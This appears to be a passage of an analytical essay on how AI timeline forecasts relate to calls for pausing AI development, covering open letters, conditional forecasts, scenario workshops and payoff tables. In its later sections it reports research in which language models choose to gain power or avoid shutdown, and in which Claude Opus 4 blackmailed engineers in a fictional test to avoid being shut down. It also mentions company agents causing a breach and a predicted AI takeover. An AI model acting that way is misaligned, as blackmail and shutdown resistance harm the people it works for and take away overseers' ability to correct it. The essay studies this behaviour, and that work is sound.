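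On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Within days, 1,324 people had signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Willison (2026) says the signatories were worried about intense competition combined with progress that automation is speeding up. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for a change of pace now. He also takes the statement as proof that many people at the companies expect automated research to accelerate soon.

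The letter is therefore based largely on a forecast by people who can see unreleased models. The news about OpenAI's agents may have persuaded some employees to sign, but a security breach isn't one of the two concerns Willison describes.

In early September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree immediately on a common pace (New York State Assembly, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Amodei wrote that AI systems across the industry were already starting to improve themselves. Readers could check this claim sooner than a forecast because it was about the present.

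In November, Lifland and colleagues made the most direct link between a forecast and a call for a pause. They argued that if a superhuman AI researcher was coming in 2027, the industry urgently needed to pause, and governments then needed to reach an international agreement. They thought companies were not on track to make such a system safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause, after predicting very rapid progress and a possible takeover by AI systems within six to 12 months.

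Forecasts clearly lead people to ask for a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's July proposal came before OpenAI's disclosure, so it can't have been a reaction to it. The evidence that forecasts lead companies to slow down is much weaker. Altman attributed OpenAI's July pause to the breach, and the company's August restrictions on Astra followed concerns about a model it had already built. Both times, OpenAI was responding to an existing system and could limit its response to particular work.

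It may still be impossible to divide the credit between forecasts and incidents. Suppose a company puts the chance of serious harm at 10% and would pause if its estimate rose above 30%. A credible forecast alone would double the odds, raising the estimate to 18%, and a breach alone would triple them, raising it to 25%. Together they multiply the odds by six and raise the estimate to 40%. The company pauses after the breach and will probably name the breach as the cause, even though it would not have paused without the forecast.

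### What "no substantial deliberate slowdown" means

The November forecast is conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause would not make it wrong. The forecasters can therefore campaign for a pause without hurting their own accuracy.

A planner who drops the condition will overestimate the chance of arrival. Suppose the system has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and a 15% chance if they do, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30% (the numbers are invented). The overall chance is

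0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% = 46.5%.

An official who needs to know when an inspectorate must be ready should use the overall chance, 46.5%. A government deciding whether to order a slowdown needs the chance without a slowdown, 60%, and the chance with one, 15%. If publishing the forecast raises the chance of a slowdown from 30% to 50%, the overall chance falls to 37.5%, but the published 60% stays correct because it assumes no slowdown.

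The condition is also ambiguous, because people are more likely to slow AI down when progress alarms them. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. Without a slowdown, the system arrives by the end of 2027 in 90% of the fast cases and 20% of the slow ones. Companies or governments slow development in 50% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones.

- If nobody could slow development down, the chance of arrival would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%, or 55%.
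- Among the cases in which nobody chooses to slow it down, only 36% have fast progress, so the chance of arrival is 45%.

A minister who asks what will happen if governments do nothing needs the 55% figure. But a grader who scores the forecast only when no slowdown occurs should expect the system to arrive 45% of the time, and so would mark down a forecaster who had answered the minister correctly. Forecasters should say which of these two probabilities they are giving.

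To grade the forecast, someone has to decide in advance what counts as a substantial pause. A workable rule might be that at least two leading companies stop their largest training runs for three months or more. Graders would then still score the forecast after a shorter pause at a single company, even if that pause delayed the system's arrival from December 2027 to January 2028 and made the forecast wrong. If a substantial pause began in June 2027, they could no longer score the forecast for the end of the year, but they could still score any forecasts from the same model for March.

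A forecast that assumes nobody deliberately slows AI development can still be self-fulfilling, because the assumption doesn't rule out speeding it up. If a rival reads that the decisive system is coming in 2027 and doubles its spending to build it first, the assumption still holds but the system arrives sooner.

### AI 2040 as a recommendation

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction, a distinction Kokotajlo also made in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

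The recommendation still depends on forecasts. One is the 2030 date, which readers need in order to judge how much time the plan would gain. Another is whether two rival governments would make such an agreement and keep it. Its authors claim only that the plan is plausible enough to aim for. A reader who commented on the project's blog doubted that the story was politically realistic, because in it American leaders accept by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence with China, whereas most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. The reader also said the story left out the possibility that Washington would take over the AI companies.

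A recommendation should be judged by whether it would produce the results it describes if governments followed it, and whether another plan would do better. It isn't wrong just because governments ignored it. This makes a recommendation harder to assess than a forecast with a date, because critics have to argue about what would happen under two plans that may never be tried.

*AI 2040* could also work as a roadmap for slowing down. Each government may be willing to wait only if it expects the other to wait, and a detailed public plan lets both expect the same schedule. But a shared plan would need inspections, which the chip industry never needed for its roadmap. A chipmaker that left the roadmap lost sales, while a country that secretly left an agreement to slow AI might gain a lead.

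The group's November forecast puts the plan's own timetable in doubt. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, persuading political leaders by 2028 will be too late to delay it. That helps explain why the group now wants an industry-wide pause before an international agreement.

### Modelling how governments respond

An earlier project tried to include people's responses in the forecasts. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose open letter that spring had called for a six-month pause in leading AI development. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which varied in how suddenly AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. Experts picked developments that would push the world towards each scenario, then listed government policies and company agreements that might affect the 20 or so most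 important developments. Teams of experts and professional forecasters turned these into questions and estimated their probabilities.

For one Metaculus question, forecasters estimated the probability that more than ten companies or other actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. An actor counted if it had trained a system with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the first transformative one. The median estimates were 51% and 68%, depending on whether governments adopted policies on AI hardware. A 17-point difference could matter to a government, since an agreement among 12 developers is harder to reach than one among four. But only five or six people answered each question on average, so one person changing their mind could shift the median. Metaculus warned against treating the figures as authoritative.

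The workshop's definition of a warning can overstate how likely governments are to act after a disaster. It defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that leads a head of state, senior minister or similar official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public, so a disaster that governments ignore does not count. Suppose leaders speak out after half of all AI disasters, pass new laws in 60% of those cases, and never pass laws otherwise. The chance of new laws is then 60% after a "moderate catastrophe" but 30% after any AI disaster. A planner who wants to know how governments will respond should define the warning by deaths or damage, not by leaders' reactions.

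One group of participants wrote a story about how a lasting pause might happen. In 2026, terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries. The scandal leads to a treaty that bans the largest training runs, and China signs it in return for access to AI chips. An alarming incident did happen in 2026 and led people to call for slower development, but a company's own agents caused it, and the immediate result was a pause at that company. The story was an illustration with no probability attached, so these differences don't make it a failed forecast. They do suggest that planners should prepare for incidents that produce a much smaller response than a treaty.

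### Text about AI in training data

Language models learn from text that includes stories and warnings about AI. If a model learns from these that AI systems deceive people and resist being shut down, it may behave that way when someone asks it to act as an AI assistant. Forecasts of dangerous AI would then help cause what they predict, even if no person read them.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading commercial models have, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents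 in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The bad action would help an AI system gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals. One group of scenarios was based on articles and podcasts, and the researchers had written artificial documents to match it. They had written none for a second group, based on textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any training as an assistant.

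| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI reduced bad choices by 14 to 18 points, which suggests existing text about AI does some harm. Adding more text about bad behaviour raised the rate of bad choices by only 6 points on the matching questions and had no effect on the others. Good examples had a much larger effect, which extended to questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

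The results changed after the later training that turns the models into assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But the harm lasted in some versions that received the bad examples only near the end of the first stage of training.

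These results don't isolate the effect of forecasts. The researchers based one test question, in which a model must decide whether its successor will be loyal to its developers or to itself, on a passage from *AI 2027*. But the text they removed ranged from science fiction to technical papers, and nobody knows how much of the 14 to 18 points came from forecasts. The researchers also added a lot of text about bad behaviour, about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly 80,000 books of 50,000 words each. The versions that added it only near the end of training used about 500 million tokens, or 7,500 such books. A widely discussed forecast could inspire many articles, but they would be a small share of the text companies train on, which is much larger than what Tice and colleagues used.

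The tests were also simple. A model that picks the bad answer to a two-option question might not act on that answer, and these models were too weak to try. The researchers had the resources to train each version only once. They also left out reinforcement learning (training by reward), which commercial developers now use heavily.

Anthropic has evidence from larger models. In a test with a fictional company, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and models from across the industry behaved badly in similar tests (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Anthropic said the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself (Euronews, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* reports that bad behaviour fell only slightly when researchers repeated a smaller version of the assistant training, so they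 concluded that the model had mostly brought it from the earlier stage of training. This supports the claim that the behaviour came from that stage, but it doesn't show which text was responsible, since a model could also learn blackmail from novels and news reports about people.

Training on documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic cautions that its methods may not keep working as models become more capable, and that its checks can't rule out catastrophic behaviour.

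*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that such lessons can be fragile. The researchers tested models of up to 110 billion parameters in an invented world where the model chooses crews for trading ships. One model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the rules and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the second stage with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that put profit first. The resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the rules about as often as before.

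The two findings are consistent if the direction of later training matters most. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, while the later examples in the trading experiment pushed against the documents. If direction does matter most, good later training could quickly remove the influence of frightening forecasts, and later training that rewards something else could remove the influence of reassuring stories. The trading experiment contained no text about AI risk, so it supports these predictions only by analogy.

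For someone deciding whether to publish a warning about AI, the possible harm from models training on it looks small, and developers can offset it with little loss in performance. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of AI behaving well worked better than removing discussion of AI, and it lowered average scores on tests of general ability by at most 4 points. Many of those examples described an AI system that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so developers need not hide the danger from the model. The case for removing text is stronger for technical details that could help a model evade its monitors.

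### The commercial objection

A sceptic could say that commercial incentives outweigh all of these effects. With the revenue they now earn, OpenAI and Anthropic would build larger models for paying customers even if nobody had ever forecast AGI. Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause and OpenAI's quick release of Astra fit this view. Commercial incentives also shape how companies train their models, because few businesses would buy an assistant that blackmails its users.

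Revenue explains why companies sell their current models, but it is a weaker explanation of how much they spend on future ones. A company that builds a data centre years before it can use the full capacity is relying on a forecast of demand. But that is usually a private business forecast, and the company may pay little attention to published forecasts of when AGI will arrive. On the evidence so far, public forecasts have probably had little effect on investment.

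The objection is weaker for slowing down. Axios describes the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, though both would prefer neither racing to both racing. A credible forecast of harm can change these incentives. The table shows one company's payoff in arbitrary units, first with no expected harm and then with a harm of 3 to each company if either races.

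| The company's choice | Rival slows, no harm | Rival races, no harm | Rival slows, harm of 3 | Rival races, harm of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Race | 5 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

Without the harm, a company does better by racing whether its rival races or slows down. With the harm, it does best by copying its rival, so both will keep to a slowdown if each can see that the other is doing so. The forecast alone isn't enough, because a company that expects its rival to race will still race. This is the strongest argument for the request in "Pacing the Frontier", because tools for checking on rivals would let companies act on a forecast they already believe.

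The larger the prize for racing alone, the more harm a company has to expect to suffer itself before it will match a rival's slowdown. In this example, that harm has to exceed 2. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 5, it would have to exceed 7. Harm to the public doesn't enter the company's calculation unless a government makes the company pay for it.
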